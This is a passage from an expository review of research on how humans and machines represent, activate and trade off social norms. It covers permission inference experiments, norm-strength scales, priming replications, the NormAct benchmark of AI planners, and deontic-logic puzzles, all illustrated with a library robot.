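Nichols and Gaus tested this with a story about mice on a farm with coloured barns. Some people read two rules that allowed the mice to enter particular barns, while others read two rules that forbade it. Everyone then judged whether a mouse could enter a barn the rules did not mention. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 adults in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), and gave another 40 adults two rules about barns that mice *must* visit. The table shows their average ratings of visiting the green barn, from 1 (not at all)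 to 6.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permitted | Green barn forbidden | Green barn required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

People inferred from permissions that the green barn was off limits, and from prohibitions that it was open. Both effects were large. People didn't infer new requirements from any of the rules, which makes sense, because a visitor who had to guess at unstated duties could never be sure of having done them all.

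The result for "must" is weaker. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty once a mouse has met its obligations. On average, participants denied that the green barn was forbidden. But their ratings of whether it was permitted were not reliably above the scale's midpoint, and varied so widely that participants seem to have disagreed.

The researchers also told a simpler version of the story to 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard that two barns were "not okay", 25 out of 35 said that the green barn was okay. Of those who heard that two barns were okay, 23 out of 34 said that the green one was not okay, a result just short of statistical significance. The children resembled the adults in these two conditions, but when they heard that mice "have to go into" two barns, 23 out of 33 said that going into the green one was not okay.

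Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be strict about norms or may confuse what people ought to do with what they can do. A simpler possibility is that a child takes "mice have to go into the red barn" to mean that mice belong there now, so a mouse in the green barn is in the wrong place. Testing children on a rule with a deadline, such as "mice have to visit the red barn before bedtime", would distinguish between these explanations.

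A real place may have both prohibitions and permissions, such as a library with one sign that forbids food and another that allows photography. When Nichols and Gaus gave participants one rule of each kind, participants still tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, but less so when the unmentioned action could do harm. A robot could reason the same way. It would treat waiting by the radiator as permitted, but would not lean a ladder against the fire door merely because no sign forbids it.

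A representation of norms should also record why something is permitted. An action may be permitted because nobody has forbidden it, or because someone in charge has expressly allowed it. Suppose nobody has ever objected to laptops in the reading room, and the librarian has told one reader that hers is fine. If the library then bans all electronic devices there, most readers must put their laptops away, but she has grounds to ask whether her permission still stands. The formula P(A), meaning that using a laptop there is permitted, was true for every reader before the ban, so it does not capture this difference.

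### Degrees of strength

The three operators also don't show how strongly a norm binds. A library may suggest that readers put their books on a trolley but require them to leave when the fire alarm sounds. Deontic logic can represent both norms as O(A), or it can omit the suggestion.

In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle (2020) tested whether people share a finer scale of strength by studying the words they use for norms. If people used "discouraged" and "forbidden" as loose synonyms, they should disagree about which is stronger.

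In the first of four studies, 120 people recruited online each ranked 23 terms, either from most to least strongly prescribed or from most to least strongly prohibited. The average correlation between one person's ranking and the group's was 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two people picked at random was lower, at 0.37 and 0.59 on a similar scale. Prescription and prohibition terms each fell into about four separate levels of strength.

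In the second study, people rated the terms from 1 to 10 instead of ordering them. For terms that appeared in both studies, the average ratings and average ranks correlated at 0.98. Malle also put some terms in two different lists and gave the lists to different people. The ratings of these terms were almost the same in both lists, so their strength did not depend much on the other terms in the list.

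In the third study, 202 people imagined learning the norms of a community they had just joined. They also rated words for permission on a scale from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Permitted" scored 0.41, "discretionary" −0.05 and "tolerated" −0.25. Even among actions that people are allowed to take, some seem more welcome than others. For example, chatting in the library's entrance hall may only be tolerated, so a considerate robot would talk outside.

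The fourth study combined both methods. Malle analysed the answers of 190 people, who first ordered eight terms and then rated how strongly a community wants, or wants to prevent, a behaviour described with each term. The rating scale ran from 1 (a little bit) to 11 (extremely). Malle kept the terms that were clearly separate on both measures.

| Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
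| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

This is good evidence that English speakers agree on the order of these words, but weaker evidence that they store norms in the same grades. People might be able to arrange words by strength, as the tasks asked, without having a strength attached to the norm about trolleys. Malle replies that several sets of words produced the same four or five levels, which suggests that the levels reflect more than vocabulary. A more direct test would be to ask one group how strong various real norms are and see whether their answers predict how much another group blames people who break them.

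Malle also left some participants out of the main analyses because their answers ran opposite to the group's. Many of them had probably misread the scale, but leaving out people who disagree is bound to raise agreement. In the third study, excluding 15 of the 101 people who rated prescriptions raised agreement from 0.57, which was already substantial, to 0.73.

Malle leaves open two questions that matter for a robot. The words may not be evenly spaced in strength, so the robot cannot assume that two suggestions add up to a requirement. A word's strength may also depend on the act, since an "unacceptable" injury is presumably worse than an "unacceptable" tie.

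### One number for each norm

Malle and colleagues propose building strength into the operator. A machine would give each action in each context a number between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (prescribed), with 0.5 meaning permitted and optional, instead of choosing between O, F and P. One could place Malle's words on this scale by spreading the eleven points evenly on either side of 0.5, which would put "suggested" at about 0.74 and "frowned upon" at about 0.31.

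The number works well in many cases. The robot can use it to rank leaving during a fire alarm above using the trolley, and can use such differences when norms clash. But picking the chair by the window and staying after closing time to help the librarian pick up a fallen shelf of books both get 0.5, because both are optional. Nobody cares which chair a reader picks, whereas most people would admire the help. Philosophers call acts like helping the librarian supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

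Raising the number for helping does not solve the problem. A value of 0.79, the one for "encouraged", still implies that the community demands help to some extent. If the textbook definition F(A) = O(not A) carries over, the value of not doing something is 1 minus the value of doing it. Going home would then get 0.21, slightly worse than "objectionable" at 0.23, even though a reader who goes home at closing time has done nothing objectionable.

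The studies by Janoff-Bulman and colleagues also support this. Students gave their "should" and "should not" scenarios almost equal weight, so a single number would treat the two as equally strong opposites. Yet the scenarios differed in how much disapproval and credit people received. Malle and colleagues could fairly answer that their number measures only what a community demands, and that praise needs a separate measure. The robot would then need that measure too. When it has nothing more urgent to do, it should help with the fallen shelf instead of trying out the chairs, but the value 0.5 gives it no reason to.

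A value of 0.5 can also result from disagreement. If half the readers think that people must give up their seat to an older visitor and the other half think it insulting to offer, the average is 0.5, the same as for the choice of chair. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to put a confidence interval around each number, which would help because the interval would be narrow for the chair and wide for the seat.

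However, the proposal uses the width of the interval to represent prevalence, which confuses how many people follow a norm with how precisely the robot can estimate the demand for it. A robot might know for certain that 40% of readers return their books on time and that everyone demands it. Its estimate of the demand would then be precise even though compliance is low. The robot would do better to store prevalence separately, along with the blame for breaking each norm and the credit for following it.

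### Goals and stops

Malle and colleagues also suggest how the three kinds of norm could steer a machine that plans its actions:

- A prescription creates a goal. The stronger the demand, the higher the goal's priority.
- A permission affirms a goal that the machine already has.
- A prohibition stops the pursuit of a goal if any action or consequence along the way is forbidden.

At the library, the prescription to queue gives the robot a new goal when it reaches the desk. Permission to use the lift leaves its plan unchanged. The prohibition on touching bags stops the plan if the next step is to push a bag off the shelf.

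Ideally the robot would check every step of a plan against every prohibition before moving, but Malle and colleagues warn that the computation could quickly become unmanageable. If the robot had 5,000 prohibitions, it would need 50,000 checks for a ten-step plan and 50 million to compare a thousand such plans. One ten-step plan would need only 120 checks against a dozen prescriptions that apply in the library.

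A computer can do 50,000 simple look-ups in a fraction of a second, so the number of prohibitions alone is no obstacle. Deciding whether a step counts as forbidden takes longer. To check a plan against "do not disturb readers", the robot has to predict who will hear it and whether they will mind. If each check took a hundredth of a second, checking one plan would take more than eight minutes for the full list of prohibitions and just over a tenth of a second for the dozen prescriptions.

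Malle and colleagues therefore suggest that prescriptions for the current context could guide most of the robot's behavior. They argue that the right ones are safe to pursue and few enough to manage. If a goal matches none of them, the robot could ask for clarification. This is a cautious form of residual prohibition, since the robot treats anything outside its duties as doubtful until someone approves it. In a library, the robot would have to ask many questions, because visitors do many harmless things that nobody has prescribed.

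A robot can also pursue a prescribed goal by forbidden means. To fetch the book, it could empty a reader's bag onto the floor to get at the shelf. It therefore needs at least the prohibitions that matter in a library. If the setting narrowed 5,000 prohibitions to 40, checking each step of a ten-step plan against them would take 400 checks, or four seconds at the same speed. Someone would probably have to tell the robot many of those 40, because people usually obey a prohibition without doing anything an onlooker would notice.

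Stopping is not always enough to comply with a prohibition. If a rule forbids blocking the aisle and a robot is already standing in it when a reader in a wheelchair arrives, the robot breaks the rule by staying still. Here it is more useful to write the prohibition, F(blocking), as the equivalent obligation, O(not blocking), because the obligation gives the robot the goal of getting out of the way. A planner should therefore treat a prohibition on an action as a reason to stop, and a prohibition on a state of affairs as a reason to end that state.

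## How a situation brings norms to mind

The robot has to pick out the 40 prohibitions that matter in a library from the 5,000 it has stored before it can check its plan against them. People seem to do this without trying. They lower their voices when they enter a library and raise them again in the street, usually without thinking of the rule. The process by which a situation brings the applicable norms to mind is called norm activation. A norm depends more on this process when it has high context specificity, meaning that it is largely limited to one kind of situation. The robot could leave a norm that holds everywhere active all day, but it would have to switch the rule about whispering on and off.

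### Libraries, litter and priming

In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) proposed that people store a norm as a link between a place and a behaviour, so that the place can set off the behaviour without a conscious decision. In their first experiment, 50 students looked for 30 seconds at a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform. Everyone who saw the platform expected to visit it afterwards, but only some of those who saw the library expected to visit it. The students then decided as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words.

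Students who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 578 for those who had seen the platform. Students who saw the library but expected no visit took 568 milliseconds, which was not reliably faster than the platform group.

The second experiment measured behaviour. Another 69 students saw the same pictures and then read ten words aloud into a microphone. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.5 for the platform group and 84.6 for those who saw the library but expected no visit. The effect is small, less than half the difference in loudness between men's and women's voices in the same experiment.

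In the third experiment, students who expected to visit an exclusive restaurant cleared crumbs from the table an average of 1.79 times while eating a biscuit, compared with 0.60 times for students who expected to visit the railway platform. A month earlier, the researchers had timed how quickly each student agreed that words such as "well-mannered" fitted the restaurant. In the restaurant group, the students who had agreed fastest tended to clear up most.

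It makes sense that the planned visit mattered, since someone who passes a library on the way to lunch has no reason to whisper. But these experiments are part of research on social priming, the idea that incidental cues change what people do, and that field has a poor record. Aarts and Dijksterhuis compared their account to a 1996 study in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), that study's two experiments had only 30 participants each, and Dijksterhuis and colleagues found a much weaker, non-significant effect in 1998.

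*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 close replications of 49 findings. Of the 18 replications by teams that included an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Sceptics may have chosen the most fragile findings to repeat, but the results about voices and crumbs are also social priming claims, and they come from small samples. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (2003), a follow-up on the library effect, is not an independent check, because Aarts and Dijksterhuis ran it themselves with one new colleague.

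The word-recognition result is more plausible. Mac Giolla and colleagues left out studies that measured only how readily related ideas come to mind, and people do generally recognise "doctor" faster after reading "nurse". A library could therefore bring silence to mind even if it doesn't lower anyone's voice. But if simple association explained the result, people who weren't planning a visit should have shown the effect too, and in the experiment they did not.

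Researchers have studied littering by observing people in real places. In one experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, students in a mailroom littered least when the floor was spotless except for a nearly finished piece of watermelon. They argue that one glaring violation reminds people of the norm that everyone else has followed.

*Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the effect of a single piece of litter but again found that people litter less in clean places. This weakens the case for norm activation, because the result that held up has simpler explanations. People may copy others, or may think that one more handbill does little harm on a dirty floor.

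In three later experiments with 552 adults, Cialdini and colleagues found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had focused them on it. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* describes experiments in which focusing people on others' disapproval reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, even when people could litter somewhere other than where they had been reminded. Focusing people on what others did had a much narrower effect. A norm as general as the one against littering can apparently stay active after people leave the place that activated it.

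### Listing the norms of a scene

Each of those experiments dealt with a single norm. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) instead asked which norms a place brings to mind, and how many. They chose eight public scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library.

Each of 119 people recruited online saw photographs of four of these scenes. A sentence before each photograph gave the participant a role, such as farm worker, because a waiter and a customer follow different norms in the same restaurant. One group answered "What are you supposed to do here?", a second group said what they were allowed to do, and a third said what they were not allowed to do. Participants had up to a minute per scene to type as many answers as they could.

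Two coders merged answers that meant nearly the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "be silent". For each scene and type of norm, the researchers then took the ten most common norms and counted how many appeared in no other scene's top ten.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average share of people who listed each top-ten norm | 37% | 38% | 27% |
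| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |

People listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, agreed less about the prohibitions, and repeated them more from scene to scene. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since bad things often attract more attention than good ones. The students in Janoff-Bulman and colleagues' study did list more prohibitions than prescriptions, but they were thinking about morality in general, without a scene in front of them.

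Norms that more people mentioned tended to come earlier in people's lists, though the correlation was modest (an absolute value of 0.26). Perhaps the most widely shared norms come to mind first.

Although whatever is required is also permitted, 37.5% of the top-ten prescriptions did not appear among the permissions for the same scene. Beller's concert experiment suggested that people can translate between "must" and "may" when a question requires it. However, they don't seem to produce permissions by going through their duties.

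A larger replication, with 120 people for each type of norm and 30 seconds for each scene, found the same differences. The researchers asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", so the word "not" cannot explain why people named so few prohibitions. They asked other people what they would want to do in each scene, or what came to mind. The wishes overlapped with the prescriptions but were clearly different. For the restaurant, only one of the top ten prescriptions was also among the top ten things that came to mind.

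These comparisons make it unlikely that people were listing wishes or loose associations, but they may still have been listing what a place is for. Someone who sees a beach may say that visitors are supposed to swim, but nobody criticises a visitor who doesn't swim. Malle's own definition of a norm also requires that people demand the action of one another. Activities differ from place to place more than manners do, so counting them as norms would make prescriptions look more context-specific than they are. Researchers could find out how many of the listed prescriptions are norms by asking a separate group how much they would mind if someone left out each action.

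### Recognising a norm

People can have trouble listing prohibitions even when they have them ready in mind. In a second experiment, Malle and colleagues supplied the actions and asked people only whether a norm applied. They recruited 360 people online and analysed the answers of 322.

Each person saw four of the same scenes, with fourteen actions for each, and pressed a key for yes or no. Some people judged whether they were supposed to do each action there, others whether they were allowed to, and others whether they were forbidden to. For each scene, seven actions were typical, meaning that people in the first experiment had often listed them for that scene. The other seven came from the lists for other scenes.

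| | Accepted, typical of scene | Accepted, from other scenes | Time to accept, typical | Time to accept, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

People accepted a typical prescription about a quarter of a second faster than one from another scene, as they would if the photograph had already brought it to mind. But they accepted typical prohibitions more slowly than those from other scenes, which the researchers could not explain. In a further study with new scenes, people were equally slow to accept both sorts of prohibition, so the earlier difference may be a fluke.

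Malle and colleagues also calculated how well people told typical norms from the others, using a standard measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of typical norms a person accepts, F is the share of norms from other scenes that the person accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A person who accepted both kinds of norm equally often would score 0. The average score was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions.

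The researchers take the low score for prohibitions as a sign that people have difficulty telling which ones belong to a scene. But the measure counts accepting a norm from another scene as an error, even if the norm does apply. If people had listed "no littering" for the beach and it then appeared with the library, "yes" would be the right answer. Since prohibitions often recur across scenes, some of these supposed errors were probably correct answers. The response times are better evidence, because people were slow even with prohibitions that clearly fitted the scene.

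To explain the difference, Malle and colleagues suggest that a scene brings prescriptions to mind directly, because people need to know what to do there, while a prohibition comes to mind only once someone considers the forbidden act. Recalling every prohibition on arrival would be wasteful, since most forbid things the person would never think of doing. For example, people at a beach don't need a reminder not to murder, but they may need an explicit rule against nudity, since some beaches allow it.

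Rejection times also fit this explanation. People took 1443 milliseconds on average to reject a prescription, but 1715 to reject a permission and 1779 to reject a prohibition. Since an action that is not permitted is forbidden, rejecting a permission may require the same slow search as accepting a prohibition.

The speed advantage could simply come from how well the action matches the scene, without any norm being involved. A photograph of a library makes people think of reading, whether or not anyone requires it, and reading is also a typical answer to what one is supposed to do there. Shouting is a typical prohibition, but nothing in the picture suggests it. One could test this explanation by asking another group whether people often do each action in the place shown. If their response times showed the same pattern, the original result could be explained without assuming that the scene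 activates norms.

The experiments have other limits. The participants were online workers in the United States, and the eight scenes were chosen to be very different from one another, so they shared far fewer norms than eight restaurants would have. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous places may bring prohibitions to mind more readily, and none of the scenes was obviously dangerous, except perhaps the cave. People also accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes, so many norms may hold in a place even if nobody thinks to list them there. The figure of 87.5% therefore probably overstates how context-specific prescriptions are.

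If the explanation is right, a robot could work the same way. It would load the library's prescriptions when it entered and look up a prohibition only when its plan included a step that might be forbidden. This would save a great deal of checking, but the robot would have to describe its own actions in the right terms. A robot that represents a step as "clear the path to the shelf" may never look up the rule about moving other people's bags.

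### Recognise the place or respond to its features

In their 2019 paper on norm-competent machines, Malle and colleagues describe two ways a machine could activate the right norms. It could identify its context and then load that context's norms. Or it could skip this step and let individual features, such as a chair, a stranger's phone or a person giving a speech, each activate their own norms. The second method relies on certain features usually occurring together. If a room has shelves, readers and a loans desk, the norms attached to each should add up to the norms of a library.

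On an ordinary afternoon, both methods would have the robot whispering. They come apart when the library hosts a party.

To recognise the context, the robot can weigh evidence rather than apply a strict checklist, since a library is still a library when its loans desk is under repair. Suppose the library holds a party on one evening in a hundred, and music is 90 times as likely at a party as on an ordinary evening. When the robot hears music, the odds of a party rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%. If it then sees trays of wine glasses, which are 80 times as likely at a party, the odds rise to 7,200:99, or almost 99%.

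The robot now loads its norms for parties, so it greets people and speaks up, as it should. But if it learned those norms in private homes, they don't include keeping wine away from rare books or checking books out before taking them home. If it had classified the setting as a library instead, it would have protected the books but whispered to the guests. It needs a third set of norms, for parties in libraries, which someone would have to supply or the robot would have to build from the other two.

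A robot that responds to features keeps following the norms about books during the party, because the books are still there. When the library's director begins a speech, the robot falls silent without first deciding that the party has become a different kind of event. However, the method works only if each norm is linked to the right feature. If the robot links whispering to shelves and speaking up to music, the two norms conflict at the party. It might avoid that conflict by linking whispering to people reading, since nobody at the party is reading.

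Features can also mislead when the nature of the event matters. A memorial gathering in the same room may have the same wine, food and soft music, but loud jokes that would be welcome at the party could hurt the mourners, so the robot has to know what the occasion is. Malle and colleagues say a context includes the place, the time, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the machine's own role. A robot serving drinks has different duties from one that has come to fetch a book.

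Relations between people and objects matter too, such as who is speaking to whom, but there are too many to check. A room with a total of 20 people and objects contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Malle and colleagues suggest that attention could narrow the search, and that a machine would do better in a setting with few possible contexts. A robot that works only in one library could learn a short list of signs that distinguish a reading afternoon from a party, a school visit or a fire drill.

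They also suggest combining the two methods. A few striking features activate some norms, and those norms make certain contexts more likely. The robot then looks for more signs of the most likely context and checks whether people are behaving as its norms predict. In the library, the shelves would activate the norm of being quiet, but the robot would hear laughter and see the librarian laughing too. It would then look for other signs of a party. The librarian's reaction matters because laughter alone could also come from a group of teenagers breaking the rule.

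Nobody has shown whether the features of a scene activate norms separately or people first identify the context and then recall its norms. The experiments with photographs cannot settle this, because in an ordinary picture of a library the features and the context are associated with the same norms. Pictures of mixed scenes, such as a party among bookshelves, would be more useful. If features activate norms separately, people should be quick to accept norms from both libraries and parties. If people first settle on one context, they should be quicker to accept only that context's norms.

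### What makes two contexts the same

Both methods depend on treating a new situation as similar to an old one. According to the 2021 paper by Malle and colleagues, no one knows how people keep track of so many contexts and usually call up the right norms for each. The first difficulty is defining a context.

Neither location nor physical resemblance is enough to identify a context. The reading room on Tuesday afternoon is a different context from the same room during Friday's party, while two libraries in different towns may be the same context. A bookshop can look more like a library than some libraries do, but customers may chat there.

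Two situations are, almost by definition, the same context when the same norms apply in both. But a robot can't use this criterion to find out which norms apply, because it would already have to know the norms to identify the context.

It is also unclear how finely the robot should distinguish contexts. If it treats every change as a new context, even readers moving to different seats, it can't use what it learned one day on the next. If it treats all restaurants as one context, it will behave in a formal restaurant as it would in a snack bar.

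Which features of a situation matter may differ from norm to norm. The rule about whispering depends on whether people are trying to read, the rule about food depends on whether there are books nearby, and neither depends on the colour of the carpet. Two situations could be the same for one norm and different for another, so the robot would not need a single list of contexts. But it would have to know what each norm depends on, and people rarely say this when they teach a norm. A child who hears "we whisper in here" has to work out whether "here" means this room, all libraries or anywhere that people are reading.

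### Noticing a norm in the middle of a task

People in the experiments of Malle and colleagues knew they were being asked about norms, but the library robot has only been told to fetch a book. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models follow norms when, as here, nobody has mentioned them.

NormAct consists of 550 simulated scenes covering eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, collecting a parcel or finding a drink in a friend's house. The planner, a language model that can interpret images, receives a first-person view, a goal and a list of possible actions, then chooses a sequence of actions. In every scene, it can reach the goal by either following or breaking a norm. For example, it can reach a bin across the road by using the crossing or by walking through traffic. The scene contains the visual cues the planner needs, but the instructions don't mention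 the norm.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene, first without help, then with a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules", and then with the specific rule.

| Help given | Goal reached and norm followed | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Broad reminder | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| Specific rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

Without help, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these figures do not show the limit of what AI can do.

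Results varied widely between tasks. Without help, the planners avoided interrupting a conversation in 68.7% of trials and respected a friend's belongings in 56.0%. A planner can sometimes obey such prohibitions by luck, for instance by happening to ask directions from someone who is free. Luck rarely helped when the goal was to find a ball that was in someone's bedroom, and the planners respected the owner's privacy in only 0.7% of trials.

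They never put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the dishes after eating. The design may partly explain this, because a scene ended as soon as the planner judged the task finished, and these norms apply only afterwards. A library robot could fail in the same way by delivering the book and leaving the ladder in the aisle.

The broad reminder helped a good deal without stating the rule, so the planners must have known more about norms than they had used. It is less clear that they had failed to notice the norm. A reminder to follow traffic rules also indicates that the user cares about them. Without it, a planner might notice the crossing and still take the shortest route, because the instructions asked only for the bin. Zhao and colleagues used a separate classifier to label the failures, and it classified 47.3% of unaided trials as failures to identify the norm. That supports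 their interpretation, but a planner's brief explanation of its plan may leave out things it considered.

To find out what sort of help works best, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro three more kinds of information. The first was five norms retrieved automatically from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations. The second was a human-written description of the relevant facts, such as the presence of a marked crossing. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small model the researchers had trained to suggest which norm might apply to a scene.

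| Information given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The retrieved norms barely helped, while the description of the facts worked almost as well as the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planner's main difficulty is identifying what matters in a scene, and that adding general knowledge of norms helps less. This would mean that a robot can have general knowledge about queuing and still fail to recognize that the four people near the desk are a queue.

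The comparison is not quite a fair test of the retrieved norms, though, because nobody checked whether they were relevant. If the search found the wrong ones, the experiment shows that the search was poor, but gives little evidence about whether the right norms would have helped.

The descriptions had an advantage because their writers already knew which norm was at stake and could leave out everything else in the room. Picking out the relevant details is most of what it takes to notice a norm. Some descriptions also gave direct hints, such as the one in the bedroom task, which told the planner to consider whether it should go in. A fairer test would describe twenty facts about the scene, relevant or not, and let the planner find the one that mattered.

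Without such inside information, NormPredictor identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance. When the researchers withheld the image from NormPredictor and gave it only the goal, compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, so the hints depended on what was in the scene. These results suggest giving the library robot a separate component to identify relevant norms while the planner works out how to fetch the book.

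A planner can notice a norm and still fail to both follow it and reach its goal. Even when given the specific rule, the three planners waited their turn in the queue in only 32.0% of trials. As the help became more explicit, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, but failures in which the planner gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. When given the rule against interrupting, the planners obeyed it in 92.7% of trials, but they both obeyed it and managed to ask for directions in only 42.7%, down from 56.0% without any help.

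## When norms conflict and when they allow exceptions

A robot that has retrieved the right norms may still be unable to follow all of them. Suppose it has promised two readers the library's only copy of an atlas at three o'clock. It will have to break at least one promise. Malle and colleagues say that norms conflict when every action available in a given context violates at least one norm.

Suppose a reader has queued for twenty minutes, received the wrong book, and walks straight back to the desk. She can fairly say that she has not broken the norm of queuing, because she has already waited. This is an exception, meaning that the norm does not bind her here. She therefore owes the queue an explanation at most, whereas the robot owes an apology to whichever reader goes without the atlas.

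Some cases can be described either as a conflict between norms or as an exception to one. If a reader collapses and the robot shouts for help, it could be that a graver norm overrode the norm of quiet, or that the norm of quiet never covered emergencies. The robot shouts either way, but if it counts the shout as a violation, it has a reason to keep it short, or to call by radio if that is just as fast. It has no such reason if it treats emergencies as an exception.

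### Duties that can outweigh one another

The philosopher W. D. Ross gave an influential account of conflicts between duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, helping others and not harming them. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning that it holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. The promise still has some weight, so the person who broke it should try to make it up to the friend.

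Ross offered no formula for weighing duties. He thought the duty not to harm people was generally stricter than the duty to help them, but he left particular cases to judgement. A robot's designer has to find a substitute for that judgement. Standard deontic logic can't fill that role. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) explains that it breaks down as soon as two duties conflict. Let A be giving the atlas to the first reader at three, and B giving it to the second.

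1. The robot must do A and must do B, so O(A) and O(B).
2. If it must do each of them, it must do both, so O(A and B).
3. Doing both is impossible, and in classical logic an impossible statement implies every other statement. Since whatever follows from a requirement is also required, O(C) holds for any action C, such as tearing up the atlas.

Logicians call this normative explosion. They can block it by giving up one of the steps, but each step looks sensible on its own.

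### What to do after breaking a norm

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that the same logic fails even when the norms are compatible, if someone has broken one of them. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. A library version has these four sentences:

1. The robot ought to bring a reader her book before closing time.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot brings the book, it tells her to wait.
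3. If the robot does not bring the book, it ought not to tell her to wait.
4. The robot does not bring the book.

All four can be true together, and none of them follows from the others. Let B stand for bringing the book and T for telling her to wait. The obvious translation is:

1. O(B)
2. O(if B, then T)
3. If not B, then O(not T)
4. Not B

In standard deontic logic, the first two lines imply O(T), because whatever follows from things that ought to be so also ought to be so. The last two lines imply O(not T). The robot is therefore required to tell her to wait and required not to. This is impossible in standard systems, where whatever is required is also permitted, so the four sentences together are contradictory.

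Changing the translation does not help, because it makes one of the four sentences redundant, although in English that sentence plainly adds something. If the third line becomes O(if not B, then not T), to match the second, it follows from the first line alone, because "if not B, then not T" is true whenever B is true. If the second line instead becomes "if B, then O(T)", to match the third, it follows from the fourth line, because B is false.

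The usual remedy is to treat "required, given that" as a basic relation instead of building it from O and "if". One ranks the possible outcomes and looks for the best of those where the condition holds. If the robot is not bringing the book, the best remaining outcome is that it lets the reader go home. A machine needs some way of reasoning like this because it will sometimes fail in a duty, and its designers will want it to behave well afterwards.

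### Adding up the cost of violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid both puzzles by leaving out the operator O. Their planner treats each norm as a statement to make true, written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. Each statement has a weight that reflects its importance. The robot may suspend a norm at any time step, but each time it does, it incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total penalty.

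This handles Chisholm's case. Suppose bringing the book has a weight of 10 and the two norms about telling the reader have a weight of 1 each.

| What the robot does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Brings the book and tells her to wait | 0 |
| Brings the book without telling her | 1 |
| Does neither | 10 |
| Tells her to wait and brings nothing | 11 |

If the book is missing from the shelf, only the last two options remain, and the robot correctly does not mention waiting.

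Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who moved between them. The robot had up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and do not let a person come to harm (40,000). The penalty for violating a norm shrank by 1% per time step, so that a violation that never ended would still have a finite total penalty.

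In one test, the robot found a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed. Vacuuming the puddle carried a penalty of 200, so the robot waited three steps for it to evaporate, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. In another test, the robot found broken glass. The person had a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step would have carried a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot vacuumed up the glass despite the damage to itself.

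In the last test, the robot could warn the person, who was on the telephone and had an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrived. The expected penalty for interrupting was 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and permanently leaving the glass on the floor added 100, for a total of 103.96. Vacuuming carried a penalty of 200, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass.

These choices are sensible, but the last one depends on an arbitrary number. The total penalty of 100 for leaving the glass comes from shrinking penalties by 1% at each step. If they shrank by 0.1%, the total would be 1,000 and the robot would damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

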